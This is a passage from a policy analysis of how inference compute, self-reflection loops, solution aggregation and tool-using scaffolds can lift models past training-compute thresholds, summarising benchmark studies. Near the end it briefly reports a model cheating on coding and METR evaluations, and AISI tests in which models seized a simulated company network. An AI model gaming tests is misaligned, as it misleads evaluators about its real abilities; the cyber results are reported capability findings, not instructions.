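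Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, draws on this work for a rule of thumb that increasing inference compute tenfold improves performance as much as increasing training compute three to ten times, though the gains often plateau after a few orders of magnitude. His earlier essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, used a middle value, equating each order of magnitude of inference compute with 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute. At that rate, giving a model trained with 10^24 FLOP 10,000 times the inference compute would be equivalent to adding 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute, so it would perform about as well as a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. If that were generally true, a threshold on training compute would do very little to limit performance.

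In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) checked this against deployed models during a fellowship at MIRI. He combined published test runs with estimates of each model's training compute, grouped the runs by training compute and number of tokens used, and averaged the ten best scores in each group. He did this for four tests covering graduate-level science, competition mathematics, expert knowledge and reasoning over long documents.

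On the GPQA Diamond science test, he compared how many tokens different groups of models needed to score 70%. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. That is a factor of 14.4, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, rather than the 1.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 25) he reports. Both numbers fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's range, so his main conclusion holds, but it takes less extra inference to make up for less training than he says.

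It may take even less computation, because he counted tokens rather than FLOP, and a model with fewer weights does less arithmetic per token. If the models trained with 10^24 FLOP had a third as many weights as the others, 14 times the tokens would take only about five times the computation.

There are other reasons to treat the figure as rough. Public test runs are scarce once they are divided this finely, and the training compute of most closed models is an outside estimate. Each point on his curves also averages whichever models did best with that number of tokens, so differences along a curve partly reflect differences between models. He looked only at single runs, which leaves out repeated sampling, the method with the largest potential gains.

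### Where the gains level off

Ruiloba Portilla found that scores flattened or fell beyond some number of tokens in models from every period he examined. Newer models could generally benefit from more tokens before reaching that point, but he found no sign that the diminishing returns were going away. Models with more training also scored higher at any given token budget.

His data also roughly fit the pattern that Villalobos and Atkinson had predicted. On a chart with training compute along the bottom and inference compute up the side, a line joining all the combinations that produce the same score is shaped like an L with a rounded corner. Around the corner, a developer can train a model less and still reach that score by using more inference compute. Further up, the line is almost vertical, so a model with slightly too little training can't reach the score however much inference compute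 it gets. According to Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many*, the useful range of this tradeoff is often a few orders of magnitude.

In Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of the two gpt-oss models, gpt-oss-120b, which had about nine times the training compute, scored higher than gpt-oss-20b at every token budget. Which model gained more from extra tokens depended on the task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as many points as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents. In general, the larger model made better use of extra tokens on the harder tests. Each rate of gain was calculated from only two settings, low and high reasoning effort, so the exact ratios are unreliable.

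This pattern matters for a pause because the tasks regulators worry about are mostly hard, and extra reasoning helps a smaller model least on hard tasks. But the comparison covers only single attempts, and someone with a reliable verifier could still run the smaller model thousands of times.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest inference budgets are now far beyond any in these datasets. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, allow a smooth flow to break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 agents proved in September 2026 that they do when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents finished about 88 hours after the first ones started.

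The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 13 million tokens per agent. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best public model at the time, then took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports an estimate by OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck that the computation cost several million dollars. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that OpenAI's whole effort, including other problems, would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices, of which about $6.5 million would be for Navier–Stokes.

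The run combined long reasoning with many parallel attempts, and OpenAI staff steered it. They started separate groups of agents on different versions of the problem. When about 100 agents solved a related problem in 50 hours, the staff gave that solution to the others and moved agents over from the remaining Millennium problems. They also passed the best ideas from one group to another.

This is strong evidence that a frontier model can make good use of an enormous inference budget on a problem whose answer a computer can check. It is much weaker evidence about older or smaller models. OpenAI used an unreleased model that it calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Training began only on 28 August, and OpenAI switched the agents to a further-trained version partway through the run. A training pause starting on 1 August would have prevented the run in this form.

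OpenAI has not published a comparison with the same number of agents running on an older model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the result came from the model and how much from the budget. The agents also had human work to build on. Quanta Magazine traces the approach to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had produced similar breakdowns under less smooth forces.

Credit for the result is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on related problems with a colleague at Anthropic, has suggested that OpenAI may have benefited from their unpublished work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw it, but can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If the data did help, it did so through training, not through the 88 hours of inference.

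The pass@k formula gives a rough idea of what a weaker model might have done. If each agent worked alone and had a one in a million chance of finding the proof, there would be about a 1% chance that at least one of 10,000 agents found it. The formula doesn't cover agents that build on each other's ideas, which could improve those odds considerably. But sharing helps only if the agents produce some useful ideas.

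### How far money can lift a model just under the line

Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the 10^25 limit in the American bill, and a typical task costs 10 cents to run. The table applies Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates to this model.

| Kind of task | Extra inference per task | Performs like a model trained with about | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks, if they don't depend on specific facts | 10 to 100 times | 10^26 FLOP | $1 to $10 |
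| Tasks that break down into steps | 100 to 1,000 times | 10^27 FLOP | $10 to $100 |
| Tasks with cheap, reliable checking | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 10^28 to 10^29 FLOP | $10,000 to $100,000 |

The first row is the best supported, since Ruiloba Portilla's corrected figure falls near the low-compute end of its range. The last row depends on the AlphaCode extrapolation and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. All three rows probably overstate how much a current model can still gain, because Villalobos and Atkinson were describing models like GPT-4, which answered with little reasoning unless the user asked for it. A model that already reasons at length before every answer has used up part of the gain.

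Extra computation at inference could probably improve a company's model on a wide range of tasks by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, which is enough to take it well past the training threshold. Larger gains are plausible where the work is easy to check, as in mathematics and much of programming. Extra inference computation does almost nothing on tasks the model practically never gets right.

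The cost also limits who would do this. A company that serves millions of requests a day can't easily pay 14 times as much for each one, and would usually find it cheaper to train a bigger model. But for someone who needs one difficult answer, even a few million dollars of inference is small next to the hundreds of millions it takes to develop a leading system. A training line therefore limits what AI can do for most users more than what it can do for a few well-funded ones who can check the answers they get.

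## Self-reflective agents

When a model makes separate attempts at a task, each attempt starts with no information about what went wrong in the others. A self-reflective agent passes that information on in written reviews, and studies since 2023 show fairly clearly when this works.

### The Reflexion loop

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into three roles, which a single language model can fill with different prompts. An actor attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. A self-reflection model then reads the attempt and the score and writes a short account of what went wrong. The scaffold saves this account in memory and adds it to the actor's next prompt. The loop continues until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the scaffold reaches its limit. The memory usually holds only the last one to three accounts, because a model can read only a limited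 amount of text at once.

For programming tasks, ordinary software does most of the evaluation. The model writes tests based on the problem description, and the scaffold discards any that aren't valid code and keeps up to six of the rest. It then runs each program against these tests.

One problem in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, is to write a program that checks whether a list of numbers is in ascending order, with no number appearing more than twice. In an experiment in *Debug like a Human* (Zhong, Wang and Shang, 2024), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote a program that wrongly rejected any list with a repeated number. A Reflexion agent could correct this mistake in two rounds.

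In the first round, the model writes its tests, one of which checks that the program accepts the list 1, 2, 2, 3. The actor then writes the faulty program. The scaffold runs it, the program rejects the list, and the test fails. The scaffold sends the program and the failed test back to the model and asks for an explanation. The model answers that it rejected any list with a repeated number, although the task allows a number to appear twice, and that it should reject a list only if a number appears three or more times.

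In the second round, the prompt contains the old program, the test results and this explanation. The actor changes the limit, every test passes, and the scaffold returns the program. HumanEval's own tests, which the agent never sees, then determine whether the program counts as correct.

The loop would have failed if the model had misread the problem the same way when it wrote the tests. The tests would then have required the program to reject 1, 2, 2, 3, and the faulty program would have passed in the first round.

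Shinn and colleagues reported that GPT-4 solved 91.0% of HumanEval in the loop, compared with 80.1% when it answered once. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the loop lowered the score from 80.1% to 77.1%. The self-written tests largely explain the difference, because only 1.4% of the programs that passed them were wrong on HumanEval, compared with 16.3% on MBPP.

The researchers also tested which parts of the loop mattered by removing them, using 50 of the hardest HumanEval problems translated into the programming language Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% when it answered once and 68% with the full loop. With tests but no written review, it solved 60%. With written reviews but no tests, it solved only 52%, because it couldn't tell when a program was already correct and damaged working ones. The 68% and 52% results each differ from 60% by only four problems, so they are weak evidence about the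 value of the written review.

The self-reflection loop did not help in every case. With the loop, an agent built on GPT-3 completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based game, but an online shopping agent did not improve after four rounds. StarChat-beta, a small open-weight model, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without the loop.

The connection to the pause was clear at the time. New Atlas' *GPT-4 becomes 30% more accurate when asked to critique itself* reported early results in which running GPT-4 in a self-critique loop raised its HumanEval score from 67% to 88%. The article added that such leaps looked possible even if the six-month moratorium went ahead.

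### Did GPT-3.5 in a loop beat GPT-4?

In *Agentic Design Patterns Part 1* (2024), the computer scientist Andrew Ng reported that an agent loop can lift a weaker model past a stronger one. By his figures, GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% of HumanEval and GPT-4 solved 67.0% when each answered once, but GPT-3.5 in an agent loop solved "up to 95.1%". If those figures were right, a model well below the 2023 letter's line would have passed it easily without further training.

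Ng's text doesn't give a source for the 95.1%, but Zhong and colleagues had published the same number a little earlier. They built a debugger called LDB, which runs a faulty program on a failed test, records the value of every variable after each block of code, and uses a model to identify the faulty block. LDB with GPT-3.5 reached 95.1% when it corrected programs that Reflexion had produced with GPT-4, which already scored 91.5%. If this was Ng's source, most of the 95.1% was due to GPT-4.

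When GPT-3.5 used LDB to debug its own programs, its score rose from 73.8% to 82.9%, still below the 87.2% that GPT-4 scored by answering once. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) later reran LDB with two generations of OpenAI's models and also found GPT-4 ahead.

*AgentCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also supports Ng. One copy of a model wrote a program and another wrote tests without seeing it, so that errors in the code would be less likely to carry over to the tests. A simple script then ran the tests and sent back any error messages. GPT-3.5 scored 79.9% in this loop, compared with 67.6% for GPT-4 answering once.

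| Source of the comparison | GPT-3.5, one answer | GPT-3.5 in a loop | GPT-4, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng's article | 48.1% | 95.1% (probably with GPT-4's help) | 67.0% |
| Huang and colleagues | 57.3% | 79.9% | 67.6% |
| Zhong and colleagues | 73.8% | 82.9% | 87.2% |
| Kapoor and colleagues, 2024 models | 73.9% | 80.2% | 89.6% |
| Kapoor and colleagues, June 2023 models | 75.2% | 82.1% | 86.5% |

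The loop's scores are fairly consistent apart from Ng's, but GPT-4's score for a single answer varies by more than 20 points. OpenAI updated GPT-4 during this period, and the prompts differed. Zhong and colleagues and Kapoor and colleagues included example tests in the first prompt, which probably helped both models. Huang and colleagues took their single-answer scores from other publications.

The last row is the fairest comparison because both models date from the same month and had the same prompts. GPT-3.5 in a loop closed about 60% of the gap to GPT-4. The looped model clearly beat the 67% in Ng's article, which was also the single-answer score in the early Reflexion results. If a regulator had set a threshold at that score, GPT-3.5 would have crossed it on this test. But 164 short programming exercises are a poor measure of a model's general power, and GPT-4 could use the same loops.

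The loops also depended heavily on running tests. Zhong and colleagues call correct test cases mandatory for their debugger. On HumanEval, where the debugger had only a few example tests, it raised GPT-3.5's score by 9.1 points and raised the score of StarCoder, an open-weight model with 15 billion parameters, by 0.6. On C++-to-Python translation, where it had all the tests, StarCoder gained 8.0 points and GPT-3.5 gained 5.4. A small model may therefore benefit a lot from a loop if it has thorough tests.

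It is less clear that reflection adds much beyond the tests. Kapoor and colleagues had GPT-4 retry up to five times whenever its program failed the example tests. With the 2024 model, retrying solved 92.0% of HumanEval, compared with 87.8% for Reflexion, and cost about a third less. The comparison is slightly biased towards retrying, since Reflexion relied on tests the model wrote itself. Kapoor and colleagues also allow that reflection might be more useful on harder problems.

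### Correction without outside feedback

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) made the general objection to self-reflection, that models cannot yet correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. In its experiments, models answered a question, reviewed the answer and answered again, with no tests, tools or hints. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. On a test of common sense, one review cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%, because many wrong options were plausible enough that the model switched to them from a correct answer.

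Some earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction because their scaffolds used the correct answers to decide when to stop. One was Reflexion's experiment on general-knowledge questions, in which the scaffold checked each answer against the official one and asked for a review only if it was wrong. When Huang and colleagues used the correct answers in this way, GPT-3.5's score on the mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without the correct answers, it fell to 74.7% after two reviews.

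A little arithmetic explains why reviewing can hurt. Suppose a model is right on 90 questions out of 100, and a review spoils 2% of its correct answers and fixes 10% of its wrong ones. It loses 1.8 correct answers and gains one, so its score falls even though a wrong answer is five times as likely to change for the better as a correct one is to change for the worse. In general, if a is the model's accuracy before the review, c is the share of correct answers it spoils and r is the share of wrong answers it fixes, a review helps only if

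(1 − a) × r > a × c

A reliable test brings c close to zero because the scaffold stops as soon as an answer passes. Such a test matters more the more accurate the model already is.

Huang and colleagues used models from 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length. Newer evidence is more favourable. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, put errors into the reasoning of open-weight models and found that many models corrected them within the same answer. Some of these models had no special training for long reasoning, which suggests that such training strengthens an existing ability.

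Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found that models often have the ability to correct their own errors but don't use it. He placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own partial answer and compared how often the model reached the right answer. A model that did so 60% of the time when the error was the user's and 21% of the time when the error was its own would have a "blind spot" of 1 − 21/60, or 65%. The average blind spot across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%.

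However, most of these errors were artificial. When Tsui took mistakes that models had actually made and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Models probably make most real mistakes because they don't know something or can't work it out, and prompting them to look again can't fix that.

Reasoning training hasn't removed the problem either, at least in small models. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) studied whether small models could find their own errors when given the correct answer. Longer corrections were associated with lower accuracy in both reasoning and ordinary models. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) describes small models as poor at writing useful feedback for themselves, but finds that they can use a general description of the task written by a larger model. Existing large models could still write these descriptions under a training-only pause.

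*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help* (2026) argues that the effect varies by task, which fits the mixed results. The 2023 finding does not hold for all models, since many now correct themselves while they reason. But an extra round of review with no new information is still unreliable, and better reasoning doesn't fully replace the advantage of a scaffold that runs tests.

### Recursive self-aggregation

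A model can also get new information by comparing several of its own attempts. In *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) used such comparisons to make a small model competitive with much larger ones, without tests or other outside checks.

One scaffold first has the model write 16 separate solutions to a problem. It then puts four of them, chosen at random, in a prompt with the problem and asks the model to write a better solution. It does this 16 times with different random groups of four to produce a new set of 16, and repeats the process for about ten sets. It picks the final answer at random from the last set. Even a solution with a wrong answer can contribute a correct step, such as a useful way to rule out half the cases.

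The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters. The table compares one attempt with a vote among 160 solutions, recursive self-aggregation, and ten rounds in which the model revised a single solution.

| Test | One attempt | Revising one solution | Vote among 160 | Recursive self-aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 43.9% | 53.3% | 68.3% | 73.2% |
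| HMMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.2% | 39.2% | 35.0% | 47.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 49.6% | 51.4% | Not tested | 56.7% |
| Reasoning Gym (games) | 53.9% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 69.0% |
| Reasoning Gym (pattern puzzles) | 42.3% | 49.2% | 46.1% | 52.0% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 41.9% | 43.5% | 48.2% | 47.4% |

Revising a single solution improved every score, which is further evidence that the 2023 objection doesn't apply to all newer models. Comparing solutions helped more, and most of the extra gain came from showing the model just two at once. The smallest improvements were on programming and factual knowledge.

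With this scaffold, the small model matched and sometimes beat two reasoning models that ran without it, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini (at its high setting). Goemans and colleagues cite this result as evidence that inference can narrow the gap between frontier models and other models, which is a problem for policies that rely on closed models staying ahead.

The result also matters for training thresholds. The MIRI draft would prohibit training another DeepSeek-R1. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, by a common rule of thumb, so a model with 4 billion weights would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP only after about 42 trillion tokens. A developer could train a model of this size within the limit, with approval and monitoring, and then use a scaffold to match a prohibited model on these tests.

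This takes a lot of inference. Each problem required about 160 solutions of up to 8,192 tokens, or at most 1.3 million tokens of writing. After the first set, the model also read four earlier solutions before writing each new one, which adds up to 4.7 million tokens of reading. An individual could afford this for a model this small, though it would be slow on a home computer.

The method has a limit, much like repeated sampling. On the mathematics tests, the share of problems with at least one correct solution in the set stayed about the same from round to round. Later rounds mostly spread correct solutions through the set, and they rarely helped if none of the first 16 solutions was correct.

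Stronger models benefit too, so the small model's advantage disappears if its competitors use the same scaffold. Venkatraman and colleagues reported substantial gains for gpt-oss-20b. They also raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, from 37.8% to 59.3%, using Google's public service with access only to summaries of the model's reasoning. Keeping a model's weights private therefore doesn't stop outsiders from building such a scaffold around it.

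### Reflection in the weights

Developers have since trained several of these habits into models. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions* (2026) describes SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to correct its earlier answers, and S²R, which also trains it to check its work. Reasoning models learn something similar from their training data. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in fine-tuning datasets. A typical example contained none in the ordinary datasets, 30 in one large reasoning dataset, and 170 in another.

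Tsui also fine-tuned a model on 5,306 examples of errors and corrections, which reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. The word "Wait" had reduced it somewhat more without any training. He found that "Wait" works through a largely separate mechanism inside the model, but users see much the same behaviour.

Training and scaffolding can also work together. Venkatraman and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach the small Qwen model to combine solutions, which improved its results with their scaffold on four of five tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only direct answers, worsened its results with the scaffold on four of the five. The published settings imply that the run used less than 10^21 FLOP, under a hundredth of the MIRI draft's limit on post-training.

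A rule that covers only training, or only scaffolds, would treat very similar systems differently. Suppose a company has released a model above the American bill's threshold and wants the model to correct itself more often. The company could not fine-tune the model for this during the pause. But if "modify" covers only changes to the weights, the company could have the scaffold insert "Wait" after each draft answer and get much the same improvement.

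A rule against self-reflective scaffolds would forbid a programmer from running a Reflexion loop around an old model but allow a reasoning model that reviews its own work within a single answer. The rule would also be hard to enforce, since the loop is short and easy to rebuild. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a loop that its developers wrote as a small module for controlling household devices, whose memory holds three reviews.

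A reflection scaffold can work with any model, and its owner can switch it off, whereas a habit of reflection learned in training is copied along with the model's weights. More importantly, training can teach a model to check its work, but something outside the model still has to run a newly written program to get its result. A regulator worried about self-correction therefore has better reason to look at whether a system can run code and tests than at whether it reflects.

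## Tool-using wrappers around smaller open-weight models

A Reflexion loop is a very simple scaffold that runs tests and feeds the results back to the model. Current scaffolds do much more. For example, they can add facts the model never learned or the contents of files it hasn't opened to the prompt, which the model couldn't work out by reasoning longer. This could matter most for small open-weight models, which have usually learned fewer facts than large ones.

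### The parts of a scaffold

A scaffold is built around a loop like the one the treasurer's agent used, which runs the model's tool calls and adds the results to its next prompt. The loop stops when the model marks the task as finished or the budget runs out.

These requests are tool calls. The prompt lists the available tools and the inputs each one needs. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and inputs in a fixed format that the scaffold recognises. The treasurer might provide tools that read the membership file, look up a bank payment and draft an email.

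Code execution is the most flexible tool, because a model that can run programs can write any other tool it needs. ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, let GPT-6 Astra run code while it played a set of simple video games. ARC Prize's write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, describes a maze game in which the model first wrote a program to find routes. It then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened in the game.

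Retrieval searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. The treasurer's agent could use it to find the club's rule on late payment. Memory carries information from one step or session to the next. A model can read only so much text at once, so in a long task the scaffold has to drop older material, summarise it or save it to a file. If the agent saved a note that the club writes its dates day-first, it wouldn't have to work that out again next month.

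A skill file contains written instructions for a type of task, sometimes with example documents or ready-made programs. For example, an organization's previous treasurer could write one on how to match payments to members when the bank has misspelled their names. The model receives short descriptions of the available skills and opens the ones it needs. Because skill files are ordinary files, the same one can work with many models.

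A scaffold can also divide a task among several agents, each with its own loop and prompt. One agent could check payments while another writes reminder letters.

Most tool-using wrappers are now routine. Goemans and colleagues think that only a few systems built on leading models advance the frontier of what AI can do. Their main example is Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model tools for browsing and debugging code. It was the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw.

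### The first systematic estimate

Davidson and colleagues made the first systematic estimate of how much these additions improve a model's performance. They sorted the techniques into five categories: tools, prompting, scaffolding, methods of choosing among solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. The table shows the compute-equivalent gains for some of these techniques, along with the one-off computation each required as a share of the computation used to train the model.

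| Technique | Changes weights? | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Yes | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Retrieval of similar text | Yes | Over 43 on one dataset, almost none on two others | Under 3.3% | Up to 1.1 times |
| Worked examples in the prompt | No | Over 26 on one language test, about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 times |
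| Agent that searches over many attempts (LATS) | No | Over 10 on short programming problems | None | About 80 times |
| Trained verifier that picks from 100 answers | Yes | Over 26 on mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | Yes | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Some of these results come from models small enough for a home computer. Toolformer, with 6.7 billion weights, outscored GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and took about 20 times as much computation to train. A model with 6 billion weights also beat one with 175 billion on mathematics problems when a trained verifier chose among the smaller model's answers.

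Only two of the techniques in the table, worked examples and the LATS agent, leave the weights unchanged. Developers now commonly train models to call tools before releasing them, so a scaffold builder can often skip the fine-tuning that Toolformer needed. The 2023 estimates for tools therefore include some training that a user today wouldn't have to do.

Several of the estimates are also fragile. LATS scored 39 points higher than a simpler agent on questions that require several steps of research. To convert this into training computation, Davidson and colleagues used the 15-point difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they assumed represented a tenfold increase in training. That makes the gain 10^(39/15), or about 400-fold, but the calculation extrapolates from only two data points. The smaller gain on programming, more than tenfold, relies on GPT-3.5 in the agent outscoring a single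 answer from GPT-4, and published scores for GPT-4's single answers differ by more than 20 points.

A large gain can also mean that extra training does little on a particular test. If a model with a thousand times the training scores only slightly higher, even a modest improvement from a scaffold translates into an enormous gain. Fine-tuning on scientific text and then voting among several answers had a gain of 1.2 million on a set of hard mathematics problems, by one method of calculation. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these results implausibly high.

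Two other problems tend to inflate the estimates. Researchers who introduce a technique often choose tests on which it does well. Some of the large models used for comparison were also undertrained for their size, which made them easier to beat. Gains from different techniques can't simply be multiplied. If tools give a gain of 20 and an agent loop gives a gain of 10, using both would probably give a gain well below 200, because they may help with the same problems.

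The survey is still good evidence that cheap additions can make a large difference on particular tasks, but it is weaker evidence about modern agents, which do things a bare model can't. For such agents, Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing different scaffolds on the same test. Little data of this kind existed in 2023, but there is much more now.

### Skill files

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 87 tasks that software could mark. Holding everything else constant, they had each combination attempt every task three times with expert-written skill files and three times without. The files raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved.

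Each file had to explain how to handle a whole class of problems, and automated checks rejected any file that contained a particular task's solution. The task instructions didn't specify which skills to use.

Even so, 16.6 points probably overstates what skill files would add to an ordinary task, because Li and colleagues dropped candidate tasks on which the files had no measurable effect. The files can also lower performance. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, describes an earlier version of the study with a similar average gain, in which 16 of 84 tasks went worse with the files. The largest drop was 39.3 points, on the kind of task the model already did well and where the file added conflicting advice.

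The gains also varied by field. Skill files added 28.8 points on natural science and 18.9 on cybersecurity, but only 11.6 on software engineering and 9.7 on mathematics. Repeated attempts work best in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, so the two methods partly complement each other. Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most with specialised procedures that are rare in a model's training data.

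The files worked because somebody who knew the procedure had written it down. When three of the combinations had to write their own skill files first, they scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no files. Sometimes the agent never found the files it had written, and sometimes the files contained errors stated with confidence. Experts could keep writing better files during a pause on training, and Li and colleagues counted about two million skills already in public collections.

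Changing the rest of the scaffold mattered less. Three of the models ran both in OpenHands, a general-purpose scaffold, and in a scaffold made by their own developer. Without skill files, each model's two scores differed by 0.9 to 4.7 points. With skill files, the difference reached about 8 points for two of the models, so a scaffold also affects how well a model uses the instructions it receives.

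### Memory and teamwork

Changing the scaffold has a much larger effect on scores in ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games with no instructions. The score measures how few actions a player needs compared with people. ARC Prize publishes some of the games and keeps a "semi-private" set for its official results.

OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3 and looked at how the test handled the model's memory. Sol writes private reasoning before each move, but the official scaffold discarded it, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. The scaffold also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%,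 and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize later made a similar comparison with GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and up to 99.9% in a second scaffold that preserved its reasoning. Extra reasoning made little difference in the second scaffold, where Astra scored 96.7% at the lowest reasoning setting, compared with 35.2% at that setting in the standard scaffold. The second scaffold also cost less to run, so a limit on computation per task would not have prevented the improvement.

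These gains come partly from removing a handicap. OpenAI trains and deploys its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so the official scaffold tested them under unfamiliar conditions. ARC Prize wanted a plain scaffold that treated every company's model alike. François Chollet, who created the test, told The Decoder that different settings raise "a potential parity issue" but are acceptable if companies report the settings and the cost.

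Anyone running an open-weight model can read all of its reasoning as text, and any scaffold can save it. But both of these experiments used closed frontier models, and a small model might have less useful reasoning to preserve.

Dividing work among several agents has produced smaller gains, at least on tests where the models already do well. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has agents complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Sol scored 88.8 as a single agent and 91.9 when OpenAI's software divided the work among several, which cut failures by a little over a quarter.

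In *Sol loves to cheat*, the programmer jumploops (2026) reported 94% on the same test with a home-made scaffold in which a supervising agent had other agents write a design document and a plan before doing the work. The programmer then found that Sol had begun to cheat, which casts doubt on the score. The evaluator METR also found Sol cheating in its own tests. It estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Comparing scaffolds by score alone may therefore favor the one that makes cheating easiest.

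### Where the model sets the limit

The same ARC-AGI-3 results also show how much the model matters. The table combines figures from OpenAI, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and ARC Prize's later report on Astra.

| Model | Games | Official scaffold | Scaffold that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Semi-private | 0.4% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | 7.8% | Not reported |
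| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Astra in the plain scaffold scored over 24 points higher than Sol in the better one, even though Sol was playing the public games, on which it does better. Replacing Sol with Astra therefore raised the score more than giving Sol a memory did. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on earlier rounds of these puzzles, examines the loops that leading entrants used to refine their answers, but concludes that frontier systems' reasoning was still limited by what the models already knew.

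The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted weakness. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both models took control of the network in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with a twelfth run cut short by an unrelated fault.

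This is about as clear as such evidence gets if only the model changed, but it is uncertain how closely the set-ups matched. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of about 73 million tokens, and gives the cost of a typical run for each Astra model. Neither it nor Mathur gives Sol's scaffold, token budget or number of attempts. A setup error also gave the Astra models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The error was in the simulated network, so Sol would have had the same advantage if it ran on the same version.

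AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. These conditions limit how far the result applies to real companies, but they don't explain why one model succeeded every time and another never did. AISI noted that better scaffolding or a bigger budget could improve the results further. A better scaffold might have got Sol through the network at least once.

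Comparisons on shared tests support the same conclusion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, reports results for Sol and Astra on the same three sets of tests. On a set that used real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category. AISI reports that in its earlier 32-step test, which had a limit of 100 million tokens per run, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16.

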